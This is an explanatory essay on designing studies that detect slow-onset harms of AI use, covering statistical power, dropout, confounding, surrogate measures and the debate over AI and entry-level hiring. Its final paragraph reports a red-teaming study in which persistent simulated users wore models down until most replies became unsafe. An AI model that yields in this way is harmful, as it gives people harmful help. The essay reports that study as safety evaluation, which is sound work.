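where *d* is the true effect in standard deviations. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5 per cent, and the 0.84 gives the trial an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect.

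For an effect of 0.10 SD, the formula gives about 1,570 people per group. At that size, chance alone typically shifts the difference between the groups' averages by about 0.036 SD. Researchers therefore treat a difference as significant only if it exceeds 1.96 times that amount, or 0.07 SD. A true effect of 0.10 SD will produce a difference above that threshold in four trials out of five.

The required sample size is inversely proportional to the square of the effect size, so halving the effect quadruples the number of people needed. Detecting an effect of 0.05 SD takes about 6,270 people per group, and detecting one of 0.02 SD takes 39,200.

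Ibrahim and colleagues had about 340 people in each group, so a simple comparison of final scores could reliably detect only effects of about 0.21 SD or more. The effects they reported, 0.19 and 0.20 SD, are close to that limit. Significant results this close to the limit tend to be overestimates, because an underestimate would not have reached significance. If the three groups in the persuasion experiment were equal in size, its limit was about 0.12 SD. Reliably detecting an effect of 0.034 SD would take about 13,600 people per group.

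Small effects can add up across people even if they never add up over time, as Ibrahim and colleagues argue. An effect of 0.05 SD moves a typical person from the 50th percentile to the 52nd, which nobody would notice. But suppose scores on a depression scale follow a bell curve and doctors treat anyone more than 2 SD above the average. If every user's score rises by 0.05 SD, the share above that threshold goes from 2.28 to 2.56 per cent. Among 100 million users, that is about 280,000 more people who need treatment.

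### When the effect grows during the study

Suppose that AI use makes people lonelier by a further 0.01 SD every month, and that 5 per cent of the remaining participants drop out each month. The researchers then have to enrol enough people to have the required number left at the end.

| Length of study (months) | Effect by then (SD) | People needed at the end, per group | People to enrol, per group |
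|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 157,000 | 165,000 |
| 3 | 0.03 | 17,400 | 20,300 |
| 6 | 0.06 | 4,360 | 5,930 |
| 12 | 0.12 | 1,090 | 2,020 |
| 24 | 0.24 | 270 | 930 |
| 36 | 0.36 | 120 | 770 |

No trial of AI users has come close to enrolling 165,000 people per group, but several have enrolled more than 2,000 in all, and the French loneliness trial had over 12,000. For an effect that grows like this, a moderate-sized year-long study is far more useful than an enormous one-month study. Extending the study from one year to two still cuts the required enrolment by more than half. A third year reduces it only slightly, because by then 84 per cent of the participants have left. After about 39 months, each extra month increases the required enrolment.

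The calculation changes if the effect levels off. Suppose it grows by 0.01 SD a month until month five and then stays at 0.05 SD. A five-month study would need to enrol about 8,100 people per group, and a twelve-month study about 11,600, because the extra seven months add dropouts without increasing the effect. The best length depends on how the effect develops over time, which is usually what the researchers are trying to discover. A sensible compromise is to plan for a year or more but measure along the way.

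### Why repeated measurements help

People differ greatly in how lonely they are, and most of those differences last through a study. If researchers measure everyone's loneliness at the start, they can subtract much of this variation and see the effect of AI more clearly. This multiplies the number of people needed by 1 − *r*², where *r* is the correlation between the first and last scores. With a correlation of 0.7, detecting an effect of 0.10 SD takes about 800 people per group instead of 1,570.

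In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, about 910 people in each of the two subject groups reached the end. Comparing only their final scores would have given a margin of error of about ±0.09 SD. Adjusting for starting scores reduced it to ±0.05 SD, roughly what the trial could have achieved without the adjustment by recruiting three times as many people.

The saving shrinks in longer studies, because a person's score in January predicts their score in February better than their score the following January. Measurements in between recover some of the saving, average out bad days and careless answers, and preserve some information about people who leave before the end.

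Researchers also need several measurements to see how an effect changes over time, though this takes more people than detecting the effect itself. Suppose an effect grows from 0.05 SD at month six to 0.10 SD at month twelve. A single measurement at month twelve can detect the effect with about 1,570 people per group. Showing that it grew requires detecting the 0.05 SD difference between the two dates. If people's scores at those dates have a correlation of 0.7, this takes about 3,760 people per group, far more than the deactivation experiment had.

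Too much measurement can itself do harm. People asked every day how lonely they feel may start to think about it more. Both groups answer the same questions, so the comparison remains fair, but the participants may become less like ordinary users.

### When more people leave one group than the other

The enrolment figures above apply only if the people who leave the study resemble those who stay. If they don't, the result can be wrong however many people enrol.

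Suppose a chatbot has no effect on loneliness, and researchers assign 1,000 people to use it and 1,000 to a control group. Loneliness averages 50 points in both groups, with an SD of 10. In each group, 100 people are severely lonely and average 70 points. Half of the severely lonely chatbot users find the daily conversations too much and quit, while everyone else stays. The average among the remaining chatbot users falls to about 49 points. The chatbot seems to have reduced loneliness by 0.1 SD, although nobody's loneliness changed and only 5 per cent of its group left.

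That error is as large as most of the effects researchers are looking for. A trial ten times the size would have the same error and a smaller margin of uncertainty, so the researchers would be more confident in the wrong answer.

Uneven dropout is common because being in the treatment group usually takes more effort. In the sycophancy trial, 15.7 per cent of people with a chatbot failed to complete all 12 sessions, while 10 per cent of those without one failed to complete the two surveys. Ibrahim and colleagues report no significant difference in dropout between conditions, but their published statistic matches a test of the three chatbot groups only. This matters little for their main results, which compare one chatbot with another, but it would matter for any comparison with the no-chatbot group. They handled the missing answers with a standard method that assumes the recorded data explain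 who drops out, an assumption that cannot be fully checked without the missing answers.

In APPROVe, 32 per cent of patients on rofecoxib and 25 per cent of those on placebo stopped treatment. HealthDay reported a statistician's view that this may have biased the graph.

The best protection is to keep surveying people after they stop using the product. A participant who gives up on the chatbot in week two can still answer the questionnaire in week twelve. The APPROVe trial eventually did something similar, obtaining extended follow-up on heart attacks and strokes for 84 per cent of its participants.

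### Rare severe harms

Averages are a poor measure of severe harms that affect very few people, such as psychotic episodes or suicide attempts. Researchers count these events instead, but a trial will often record none.

A study may observe no cases of a harm even when the risk is real. If each person has a probability *p* of suffering the harm, the chance that none of *n* people will suffer it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This chance is about 5 per cent when *p* equals 3/*n*, so if a study finds no cases among *n* people, the true rate may still be as high as about 3/*n*.

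Participants in Kirk's four-week trial could press a button during any conversation to report harm, but they used it only for technical problems. With no harm reports from the 1,996 people who had at least one conversation, the true rate of such reports could still be as high as about 1 in 665. In a product with 100 million users, that would be about 150,000 people. To rule out a rate above 1 in 100,000, researchers would need 300,000 participants and no harm reports from any of them.

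Most kinds of severe harm also occur without AI, so researchers usually have to detect an increase over a background rate. If 1 person in 1,000 would normally have a crisis during the study and AI use doubles that risk, a trial needs about 23,500 people per group to detect the difference reliably.

Researchers sometimes measure a study's size in person-months, so 12,000 people followed for one month count the same as 1,000 followed for a year. The two studies are equally informative if the risk is constant. But if the harm begins only after six months of use, the one-month study cannot detect it, however many people take part.

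A trial may also include few of the people at greatest risk. Kirk and colleagues sampled the general population, and they note that reports of mental health crises suggest some vulnerable users come to serious harm. If one user in 1,000 is this vulnerable, a representative trial of 2,000 people will include about two.

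## How can AI's effect be separated from everything else that changed?

Few trials will be large and long enough to show how years of AI use affect people, so much of the evidence will have to come from people who choose how much they use AI. Confounding usually gets worse the longer researchers follow them.

Suppose that each month 1 per cent of people go through an upheaval, such as a divorce or the loss of a job, that affects both how lonely they are and how much they use a chatbot. This will happen to one participant in 100 during a four-week study, but to about one in five over two years. In that time there may also be a recession, a ban on phones in schools and several generations of AI models, and anyone who simply compared people before and after would attribute the combined result to AI.

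### A harm that does not exist

In this example, chatbots have no effect on loneliness. Of 1,000 people, 300 start out lonely. Half of the 300 become heavy users, but only a fifth of the other 700 do. However much people used the chatbot, 60 per cent of those who started out lonely are lonely a year later, as are 10 per cent of the rest.

| At the start | Heavy users | Of whom lonely a year later | Light users | Of whom lonely a year later |
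|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lonely | 150 | 90 | 150 | 90 |
| Not lonely | 140 | 14 | 560 | 56 |
| Everyone | 290 | 104 (36%) | 710 | 146 (21%) |

Heavy users end up with a loneliness rate 15 percentage points higher than that of light users, even though the chatbot had no effect on loneliness. The gap comes from self-selection, since lonely people were more likely to become heavy users. This is also reverse causation, because the supposed effect (loneliness) led to the supposed cause (chatbot use).

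The error disappears if we compare heavy and light users separately among people who started out lonely and people who did not. The rate is then 60 per cent for both heavy and light users in the first group, and 10 per cent for both in the second. But this works only because starting loneliness is the only difference that matters here and the researchers measured it well. If some of the 300 were far lonelier than others, they might be both the most likely to choose heavy use and the least likely to recover. Researchers who asked only a single yes-or-no question about loneliness would miss that difference, and part of the false gap would remain.

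### When loneliness is both a result and a cause of use

Adjusting for people's starting point does not account for later changes. In a second example, the chatbot does cause harm. From January to June, 500 people use it heavily and 500 lightly, for reasons unrelated to loneliness. By July, 40 per cent of the heavy users are lonely, compared with 20 per cent of the light users.

People then reconsider how much to use the chatbot. Of those who are lonely in July, 80 per cent use it heavily for the rest of the year, compared with 20 per cent of the others. To keep the sums simple, we assume that use after July has no further effect. In December, 60 per cent of those who were lonely in July are lonely, as are 10 per cent of the others.

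If everyone had used the chatbot heavily all year, 30 per cent would be lonely in December, compared with 20 per cent if everyone had used it lightly, so the true effect of heavy rather than light use is 10 percentage points. Researchers can get three different answers when they compare the 220 people who used it heavily all year with the 340 who used it lightly all year.

| Method | Lonely in December, heavy all year | Lonely in December, light all year | Gap |
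|---|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 46% | 13% | 33 points |
| Compare only people who were equally lonely in July | 60% or 10% | 60% or 10% | None |
| Weight people by how likely their choice was | 30% | 20% | 10 points |

Without adjustment, the gap is too large, because many people who were lonely in July chose heavy use afterwards. Ordinary adjustment for July loneliness corrects that error but also removes the harm from the estimate, because in this example all of the harm occurs through people becoming lonely by July.

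Adjusting for loneliness in July can make a harmful product look protective. Someone who is lonely in July despite light use is probably lonely for another reason, such as a recent move to a new city, and that reason may still apply in December. Among people who are lonely in July, the light users may therefore be lonelier in December than the heavy users.

The third method is a marginal structural model. Researchers estimate how likely each person was to choose their level of use, given their history up to that point, and then count each person as one divided by that probability. In July, lonely people had a 0.8 probability of choosing heavy use, so each one who did counts as 1.25 people. People who were not lonely had a 0.2 probability, so each one who chose heavy use counts as five. The 160 year-long heavy users who were lonely in July therefore count as 200, and the 60 who were not count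 as 300. This is the same mix as among all 500 heavy users in July, before anyone changed their habits.

The method assumes that researchers have measured everything that influences both later use and later loneliness, and that they did so before people changed their use. If a participant's marriage ends in August and their use changes before the next survey in December, the weights will be wrong. The method also requires some people of every kind at every level of use. If 99 per cent of lonely people chose heavy use, each lonely light user would count as 100 people, and the result would depend on a few participants. The problem is plausible, since Folk and Dunn found some evidence that loneliness and chatbot use each predict the other.

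### What hormone therapy taught epidemiologists

In a well-known case from medicine, studies of women who chose hormone replacement therapy disagreed with a trial. The therapy relieves the symptoms of menopause, and by the 1990s many doctors thought it also protected the heart. *Randomized Trials Built on Sand* cites a 1998 analysis that combined many observational studies, in which researchers compare women who take hormones with women who don't, without deciding who takes them. The analysis found that women who took oestrogen with progestin had about a third less coronary heart disease.

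*Risks and benefits of estrogen plus progestin in healthy postmenopausal women* (2002) reports on the Women's Health Initiative's randomised trial of the same combination in 16,608 women aged 50 to 79. The trial was due to last 8.5 years, but the researchers stopped it after an average of 5.2 because the harms outweighed the benefits. Women on hormones had 29 per cent more coronary heart disease than women on a placebo, with a plausible range of 2 to 63 per cent.

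Self-selection is part of the explanation. *Coronary Artery Disease in Women* points out that women who took hormones tended to be richer and healthier, to exercise more and to seek more medical care. All of these could protect the heart even if hormones had no effect.

The observational studies also began following women too late. *Point*, a contribution to a debate among epidemiologists, explains that they mostly began with women already taking hormones. In the trials, heart attack risk rose in the first years of use and then fell. The observational studies therefore often left out women who had a heart attack soon after starting hormones, and the women they did include were past the period of raised risk. When researchers analyzed the Women's Health Initiative's own observational study by how long women had taken hormones, the results were consistent with the trial.

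The women in the two kinds of study may also have differed. *Advances in hormone replacement therapy* reports that the trial's relative risk of heart disease was 0.89 for women within ten years of menopause, 1.22 for those 10 to 19 years past it and 1.71 for those further past it. Most women in the trial started hormones long after menopause, as *Menopausal Hormone Therapy and Cardiovascular Risk* notes, and younger women may face a different risk. So the trial's average was a poor guide for a woman of 51, even though random assignment had dealt with the confounding.

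Weak designs can exaggerate harm as well as hide it. *Bias in Observational Studies* reanalysed the trial's breast cancer data as an observational study would have. The hazard ratio, which compares the rate of cancer in the two groups, rose from 1.10 to 1.68. Part of the increase came from not starting follow-up until years after women began taking hormones, and part from asking the women afterwards how long they had taken the hormones.

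Researchers who study AI can avoid some of these mistakes by recording when each person started using it and by following people who quit. A survey of people who have used a companion app for three years leaves out everyone who deleted it after a bad first month. The deactivation experiment by Zhao and colleagues has the same gap, because it recruited only current users.

### Finding changes in use that people did not choose

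Researchers can avoid much of the self-selection if something other than people's own circumstances changes how much they use AI. In a randomised encouragement design, researchers offer a random half of participants a reason to use AI, such as a free two-year subscription, and leave the choice to them. Suppose the offer raises the share of regular users from 30 to 50 per cent, and the group with the offer ends up 0.02 SD lonelier on average than the other group. The offer turned a fifth of the group into regular users, so the effect on those people is 0.02 divided by 0.2, or 0.10 SD.

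This calculation assumes that the offer affects loneliness only by changing AI use. A daily instruction to discuss personal matters, as in the French loneliness trial, could violate that assumption. The result also applies only to people who change their AI use because of the offer. The biggest drawback is that the trial needs 25 times as many people as one in which everyone complies, because the difference between the groups is only a fifth of the true effect.

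In a staggered rollout, researchers can compare places that get a product early with places that get it later. The comparison assumes that both would otherwise have changed in the same way, which is doubtful if the company launches first where it expects the most demand. Slow harms create a second problem, because the early places keep changing long after the launch. Suppose a chatbot makes people lonelier by 0.01 SD a month, and a company launches it in the north of a country in January and in the south a year later. During the first year the south is a sound comparison, and the north ends the year 0.12 SD lonelier. In the second year loneliness rises at the same pace in both, so a researcher who used the north as the comparison for the launch in the south would find no effect.

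Bans and outages, by contrast, take AI away from people who did not choose to stop using it. Italy banned ChatGPT for a month in 2023. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) compared over 8,000 professional GitHub users in Italy and other European countries. The Italians' output fell by about half in the first two business days of the ban and then recovered. Searches for tools to bypass censorship rose, so many people probably regained access.

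A year later, the same researchers published *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), an analysis of more than 36,000 users. It found that less experienced programmers briefly wrote more and better code without ChatGPT, while experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks. The change in findings suggests that results can depend heavily on whom researchers include and how they measure output, even when nobody in the study chose the ban.

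A one-month ban, like a short deactivation experiment, misses any harm that takes longer to reverse, and an outage of a few hours can at most show how much people rely on a tool. Researchers also need an outcome that someone was already recording. Programmers' code and share prices are both recorded daily, and another team used share prices to study the Italian ban, according to WashU (2023). To study loneliness, researchers would have needed regular surveys already under way in both Italy and a comparison country.

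Another approach compares people with themselves. If someone is lonelier in months when they use a chatbot more, their personality and upbringing can't be the reason, because those are the same in every month. A failing marriage still could be, because it can change from month to month. This method also assumes that effects pass quickly. If heavy use in March causes harm that lasts into June, the person may be just as lonely in June despite using the chatbot less, and the comparison won't show the harm.

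Researchers can also test for confounding by checking an outcome that AI could not have affected. If heavy chatbot users are lonelier than light users in 2026, old survey answers may show how lonely the same people were in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. A gap of the same size in 2021 would suggest that chatbots did not create it. Rismanchian and colleagues used a similar check in their study of ALEKS, comparing word problems with graph problems that students could not paste into a chatbot. These checks help only if the same confounders affect both outcomes. For example, equal rates of hay fever among heavy and light users would be little evidence about whether divorce explains the heavy users' loneliness.

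### Harm to people who never use AI

All these methods need a comparison group that AI has not affected. Spillover, an effect of one person's AI use on people who do not use it, can make such a group impossible to find. When an office worker asks a chatbot a question instead of a colleague, the colleague loses a conversation too. Suppose researchers give a chatbot to half the staff of an office, and this raises loneliness by 0.10 SD among users and by 0.06 SD among their colleagues in the control group. By comparing the two groups, the researchers would estimate a harm of 0.04 SD, less than half the harm to users, and would miss the harm to their colleagues.

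Jobs are a more serious example. If companies use AI for work they used to give to new graduates, the applicants they don't hire lose out. Some of those applicants may never have used AI, and they then compete for jobs elsewhere. A trial that gave AI to randomly chosen graduates would miss this harm, because employers' use of AI would affect graduates in the trial whether or not they were given it.

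### The dispute over entry-level hiring

The best-known evidence comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, first released in August 2025 and revised in August 2026. For the revision, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from the payroll company ADP covering 3.5 to 5 million employees a month. They ranked occupations by exposure, an estimate of how much of the work a language model could do, and divided them into five groups.

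Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 per cent in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI and grew by about 10 per cent in the other three. Employment in the exposed jobs was 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with the others (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81). By the same measure, the shortfall was 15 per cent in July 2025. Companies mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them.

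Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no comparable gap among experienced workers, which makes a slump across whole occupations a less likely explanation. The declines were also concentrated in jobs where people use AI mainly to automate tasks. However, they call their results descriptive and do not claim to have measured AI's effect. They also did not find widespread job losses. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators June 2026 Update* (2026) lists several other studies that found little or no effect on total employment. Those findings are compatible with a large fall in employment among young workers, because young workers make up less than a tenth of the payroll sample.

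Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026), in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, call ChatGPT's launch "a faulty natural experiment". They found that the risk of unemployment in exposed occupations began rising in early 2022, months before the launch, and that the rise tracked interest rates. When their model left out interest rates, AI exposure seemed to have a large effect after the launch, but the effect was no longer significant when the model included rates.

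Frank and colleagues' unemployment data cover people who have lost a job and can claim benefits, so the data would miss graduates who never found one. But they also examined millions of LinkedIn profiles and found that graduates from 2021 onwards were entering AI-exposed jobs at lower rates. This gap also opened before ChatGPT.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues accept that some trends began earlier. Young people's employment in AI-exposed jobs rose sharply during the pandemic and then fell back. They calculate that the gap between the most and least exposed jobs has moved by about 30 points since its mid-2020 peak, and that 13 of those points reversed the pandemic rise. The other 17 came after November 2022, and the gap kept moving as interest rates levelled off and then fell. Adjusting for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates barely changed their estimate, although their measure of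 sensitivity dates from before 2020 and mostly reflects goods-producing industries.

Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, propose remote work as a different confounder. Employers may hire fewer juniors when staff work from home, because beginners are then harder to supervise and learn more slowly. Using 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements from four countries, they found that exposure to AI and exposure to remote work each predicted a fall of about five percentage points in the junior share of hires by 2025. When they included both in the same model, the effect of remote work remained, but the effect of AI shrank sharply.

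Occupations' AI exposure and their suitability for working from home have a rank correlation of 0.77, so estimates of AI's separate effect depend heavily on the few occupations that have one without the other. Bank tellers and receptionists have high AI exposure but can't easily work from home, while family therapists can work from home but have low AI exposure. Researchers at Rothamsted had the same difficulty separating the effects of nitrogen and acidity on Park Grass until they added chalk to change the acidity independently, but nobody can assign AI exposure to occupations in that way.

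The management scholar Peter Cappelli told Fortune (2026) that Lambert and Schindler's paper has "only very indirect measures of remote work". Lambert and Schindler partly answer this with a test in which firms and regions that had actually advertised remote jobs in 2021–22 later hired fewer juniors. But when Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted their payroll data for the same measure of remote work, the fall in the most exposed jobs relative to the least exposed shrank only from 18 to 15 per cent. The disagreement seems to come partly from the data and is unsettled.

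Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation halves the fall, from 18 to 9 per cent, but the payroll data can't show whether this adjustment is right. If the pandemic left graduates less well prepared, education is a confounder and the lower figure is better. If AI replaces the kind of knowledge that universities teach, education is part of how AI causes harm, and adjusting for it removes some of the effect, as adjusting for July loneliness did.

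**Ageing.** Employment among workers aged 22 to 25 could also fall without employers targeting them. About a quarter of them turn 26 each year, so the group shrinks quickly when all hiring slows. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) describes this objection. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the gap also appears in jobs that do not require a degree and among people aged 18 to 21, whose employment depends on new hiring in both exposed and unexposed jobs.

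If AI is causing the fall in employment among young people in exposed occupations, one might expect the fall to be greatest in firms that use AI. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) tested this in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* by linking a survey of 25,000 Danish workers at 7,000 workplaces to official employment records. They found the same decline in Denmark, but workplaces that encouraged staff to use chatbots cut their junior staff no more than others did. In contrast, a US study by Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger found that junior employment fell relative to senior employment within firms that adopted AI. The US study identified those firms from their job advertisements for people to integrate AI, whereas the Danish study asked workers directly.

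The Danish result is strong evidence against the simplest story, in which a firm buys chatbots and stops hiring juniors, but weaker evidence against a market-wide effect. Firms without chatbots might hire fewer juniors because they expect to adopt AI soon, or because they are losing customers to firms that have it. In either case, junior hiring would look similar at adopters and non-adopters. The employers also chose whether to encourage chatbots, and the records end in December 2024.

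ADP's clients are not typical of American employers. From 2022 to 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed jobs was 13 points in ADP's payroll sample but 2 points in a national survey, too small to distinguish from zero. The two sources give similar results for professional, information and financial services and differ mainly on education, health and public administration. Some of the young people missing from ADP's firms may have found work at firms outside the sample.

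Government payroll data support the direction of the change. *You're (not) Hired* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, found that employment of people aged 22 to 24 fell by 12 per cent over ten quarters in the most exposed combinations of industry and state. Interest rates may account for up to a quarter of the relative decline. However, *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) found no spike in graduate unemployment in the summer of 2026, even when counting people who wanted a job but were not looking for one. Both findings can be right, because graduates who take jobs in less exposed occupations would not appear as unemployed.

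The studies make it likely that young people have lost ground in AI-exposed jobs in the United States, but they do not establish how much of the loss is due to AI. Longer records alone won't settle this, because AI use, remote work and graduates' prospects will keep changing together.

### Randomising whole schools, firms or regions

Researchers can capture some spillover by giving or withholding access for whole groups. If every pupil in 80 schools gets a chatbot and nobody in 80 others does, the comparison includes the effect of pupils talking less because their classmates stop asking each other for help. Researchers can isolate the spillover by also varying the share of pupils who get access. They can then compare pupils without access in schools where 75 per cent have it with pupils in schools where nobody does, to measure how other people's use affects non-users.

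Randomizing whole schools takes many more pupils than randomizing individuals, because pupils at the same school resemble each other. The required number is multiplied by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of people in each group and *ρ* is the share of the variation that lies between groups. With 200 pupils per school and a *ρ* of 0.05, the factor is about 11, so detecting an effect of 0.10 SD takes about 17,200 pupils, or 86 schools, in each half of the trial.

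Comparing regions is harder still, because a country has few of them. Suppose only 1 per cent of the variation in loneliness lies between regions. With ten regions in each arm of the trial, researchers could not reliably detect an effect below about 0.12 standard deviations, even if they surveyed every inhabitant.

Random assignment of groups also fails to capture effects that cross their boundaries. Suppose AI helps randomly chosen firms win customers from their rivals, so that they hire 5 per cent more staff and the rivals hire 5 per cent fewer. The measured effect would be a rise in employment of about 10 per cent, although the total number of jobs had not changed. Assigning AI by region instead of by firm would capture more of this competition, but graduates move between regions and companies sell across them. To measure what AI does to entry-level hiring in a whole country, researchers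 would have to compare it with other countries, and governments do not adopt AI at random.

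## Can a short test stand in for a long one?

Developers often have to decide within weeks whether to release a model, so they cannot wait for a two-year trial. They need a surrogate measure, something measurable early that predicts a later outcome. Medicine has used such measures for decades. In *Surrogate endpoints*, Ellenberg (1993) gives the example of high blood pressure. Lowering it brings a patient no immediate benefit, but trials had amply shown that doing so reduces the risk of heart attack and stroke. Researchers with a new blood pressure drug therefore only had to show that it lowered blood pressure.

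A chatbot equivalent might be a score from simulated conversations that predicts how lonely or dependent users will be in a year. Several such scores exist, but they are useful as surrogates only if someone has checked their predictions against what later happened to users.

### The surrogate index

Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, describe a way to combine several early measures into one prediction. It requires two sets of data. The first covers people whose early measures and long-term outcomes are both on record, such as former pupils whose test scores and later earnings researchers can look up. From these data the researchers calculate *h*(*s*), the average long-term outcome of people with early measures *s*. The second set comes from a short randomised trial, in which they record *s* for everyone but do not wait for the outcome. They then work out *h*(*s*)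 for each participant and estimate the long-term effect as

average *h*(*s*) in the treatment group − average *h*(*s*) in the control group.

The estimate depends on three assumptions. The two trial groups must be alike at the start, which random assignment ensures. The link between early measures and outcome must be the same in the trial as in the older data. Finally, the treatment must affect the outcome only through *s*, so that people with the same early measures have the same expected outcome whether or not they were treated. Athey and colleagues prove that the two data sets cannot show these assumptions to be false. Checking them requires at least one trial long enough to observe the outcome itself.

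Athey and colleagues tested whether early results could predict later ones, using nine years of records from randomised trials of a job training programme in four places in California. They set aside the long-term results from one place, Riverside, and predicted them using data from the other three. A prediction based on employment over the first year and a half came close to the programme's actual nine-year effect on employment. Its standard error was 35 per cent smaller than that of the direct estimate, because it leaves out the chance events of later years. The smaller standard error can mislead, because it doesn't account for the risk that an assumption behind the prediction is wrong.

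### How the index can get the sign wrong

Suppose a school wants to know how a homework chatbot will affect exam marks in two years. As an early measure, the school uses the number of exercises a pupil completes each week. In records from before chatbots, pupils who completed *s* exercises a week later scored 40 + 0.5*s* on average. In a one-month trial, pupils with the chatbot complete 30 exercises a week and the others complete 20.

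| | Chatbot | Control | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exercises a week, *s* | 30 | 20 | +10 |
| Predicted mark, *h*(*s*) | 55 | 50 | +5 |
| Effect of doing less of the thinking (not measured) | −8 | 0 | −8 |
| Actual mark two years later | 47 | 50 | −3 |

The index predicts a gain of five marks, but the pupils lose three. They do more exercises but think less about each one, and the school doesn't measure how much they think. The true effect is the predicted effect plus the treatment's effect through everything left unmeasured, so the prediction has the wrong sign whenever the unmeasured effect is opposite and larger. This is roughly what happened in the Turkish maths trial, where pupils with the plain chatbot solved more practice problems and then did worse in the exam.

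A second early measure can help. If the school had also given a short unassisted test at the end of the month, it might have noticed the problem. Athey and colleagues make the same point about advertising. Clicks on informative advertisements predict purchases, but a clickbait advertisement can attract clicks from people with no interest in the product. Also measuring the time people then spend on the seller's website makes the prediction less vulnerable to clickbait.

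An index can also fail because an average hides differences between people. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) describes a change that greatly increases use among loyal subscribers and slightly reduces it among those close to cancelling, so average use rises but more people cancel.

### Heart drugs that improved the early measure and raised deaths

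After a heart attack, patients whose hearts produce frequent extra beats are more likely to die suddenly, so it seemed reasonable that drugs which suppressed the extra beats would save lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested this in patients whose extra beats the drugs had already been found to suppress. Researchers randomly assigned them to continue with a drug (encainide or flecainide) or take a placebo. The surrogate measure, the frequency of extra beats, had therefore already improved in the patients who got the drugs.

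After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs (8.3 per cent) had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5 per cent), according to Journal Watch (1991). The researchers had stopped this part of the trial early because of the deaths. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* puts the risk of death from a disturbed heart rhythm, which the drugs were supposed to prevent, at 3.6 times the risk on placebo. The researchers could not explain how the drugs had increased the risk of death.

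Extra heartbeats predicted death well in untreated patients, but that did not mean a drug's effect on them would predict its effect on deaths. *Use of surrogate endpoints in health technology assessment* describes three levels of evidence for relying on an early measure. The weakest is a plausible biological reason for the link between the measure and the outcome. The next is a correlation between the two across individuals. The strongest is evidence from randomised trials that treatments with a larger effect on the early measure also have a larger effect on the outcome. Blood pressure had evidence from trials, while extra heartbeats had only plausibility and correlation until CAST.

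*Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors wrongly extended CAST's result from high-risk patients who had recently had heart attacks to people with quite different heart conditions. A surrogate's success or failure in one group is weak evidence of how it will perform in another.

### How Google measured what users had learned

A search company that shows more ads earns more at first, but if the ads are poor, people gradually learn to ignore them. In *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) explain how Google measured this learning, which they call "ads blindness", and its opposite, "sightedness".

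Running an ordinary experiment for longer was not enough to measure changes in users' habits. After three months, people in the treatment group click at a different rate partly because they see different advertisements and partly because their habits have changed. The first effect is usually much larger and varies with the season and with other changes to the site, so small shifts in it can hide the second. Hohnhold and colleagues tried to correct for this statistically and found it basically impossible.

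The researchers solved this problem by showing both groups the same advertisements at the end of the treatment period. Any remaining difference in how often people clicked had to come from what they had learned. This method gave no result until the end, so the researchers added a second experiment. Each day they picked a new random set of browsers from a pool that normally got the old advertisements, and gave them the new ones for that day only. These browsers and the long-term treatment group saw the same kind of advertising that day, but only the long-term group had weeks of experience with it. Comparing the two let Google track the learning as it happened.

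After each of ten changes to the advertising system, people's willingness to click moved towards a new level, quickly at first and then more slowly, with about the same learning rate each time. Curves this regular can be extrapolated. Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026) report in *Evaluating for the Long Term* that when social media companies change how they rank posts, half of the eventual effect on daily use can take about a month to appear. If the rest follows the same kind of curve, a one-week test captures about 15 per cent of the final effect and a three-month test about 88 per cent.

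Google then built a model to predict the learning from measures available early, mainly the quality of the advertisements. It had few data points, because each was a study that usually took about three months, and the effects of changes to the page's design were much harder to predict. Even so, the research led Google to cut the number of advertisements on its mobile search pages by about half over two years, and Hohnhold and colleagues report that both users and the business benefited.

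A chatbot company could copy the design by giving a random half of its users a warmer model for three months, then giving everyone the same model and surveying both groups. If the first group still confided in the chatbot more, or felt lonelier, the difference would be in the users, since both groups would be using the same model. Zhao and colleagues did something similar when they surveyed people two weeks after their deactivation experiment ended.

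### How often do early results reverse?

Google's success might suggest that short tests are usually good enough. Sigerson and colleagues collected the views of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities, who mostly agreed that an effect rarely changes direction over time. In a review of 200 experiments at Netflix, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months in 95 per cent of cases.

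But the exceptions matter for slow-onset harm. Facebook withheld some of its filters against low-quality content, such as clickbait, from a random group of users. After a month these users were more active than others by most measures, but after two years they were less active. When YouTube demoted "trashy" videos, people watched 0.5 per cent less after three weeks, but by three months they were watching more than the comparison group.

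The reassuring figure may not apply to AI harms. Two months is short compared with the delays at Woburn or in the Chinese exam data. The platforms were mostly predicting activity and revenue, and a company would record a person's rising chatbot use as a success even though that person might be growing dependent on it. Platforms also tend to end experiments early when the results look bad, so they know less about how harmful changes develop. The experts said systematic public evidence on reversals is scarce.

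### Tests with long conversations

Several research teams now test models in conversations much longer than those in a typical release test. Salmani and Lewis (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, used a language model to play a user who kept pursuing a harmful request and an automatic classifier to judge each reply. Three openly available models gave safe first replies 85 to 100 per cent of the time. The rate was 38 to 61 per cent by the sixth reply and 15 to 44 per cent by the fifty-first.

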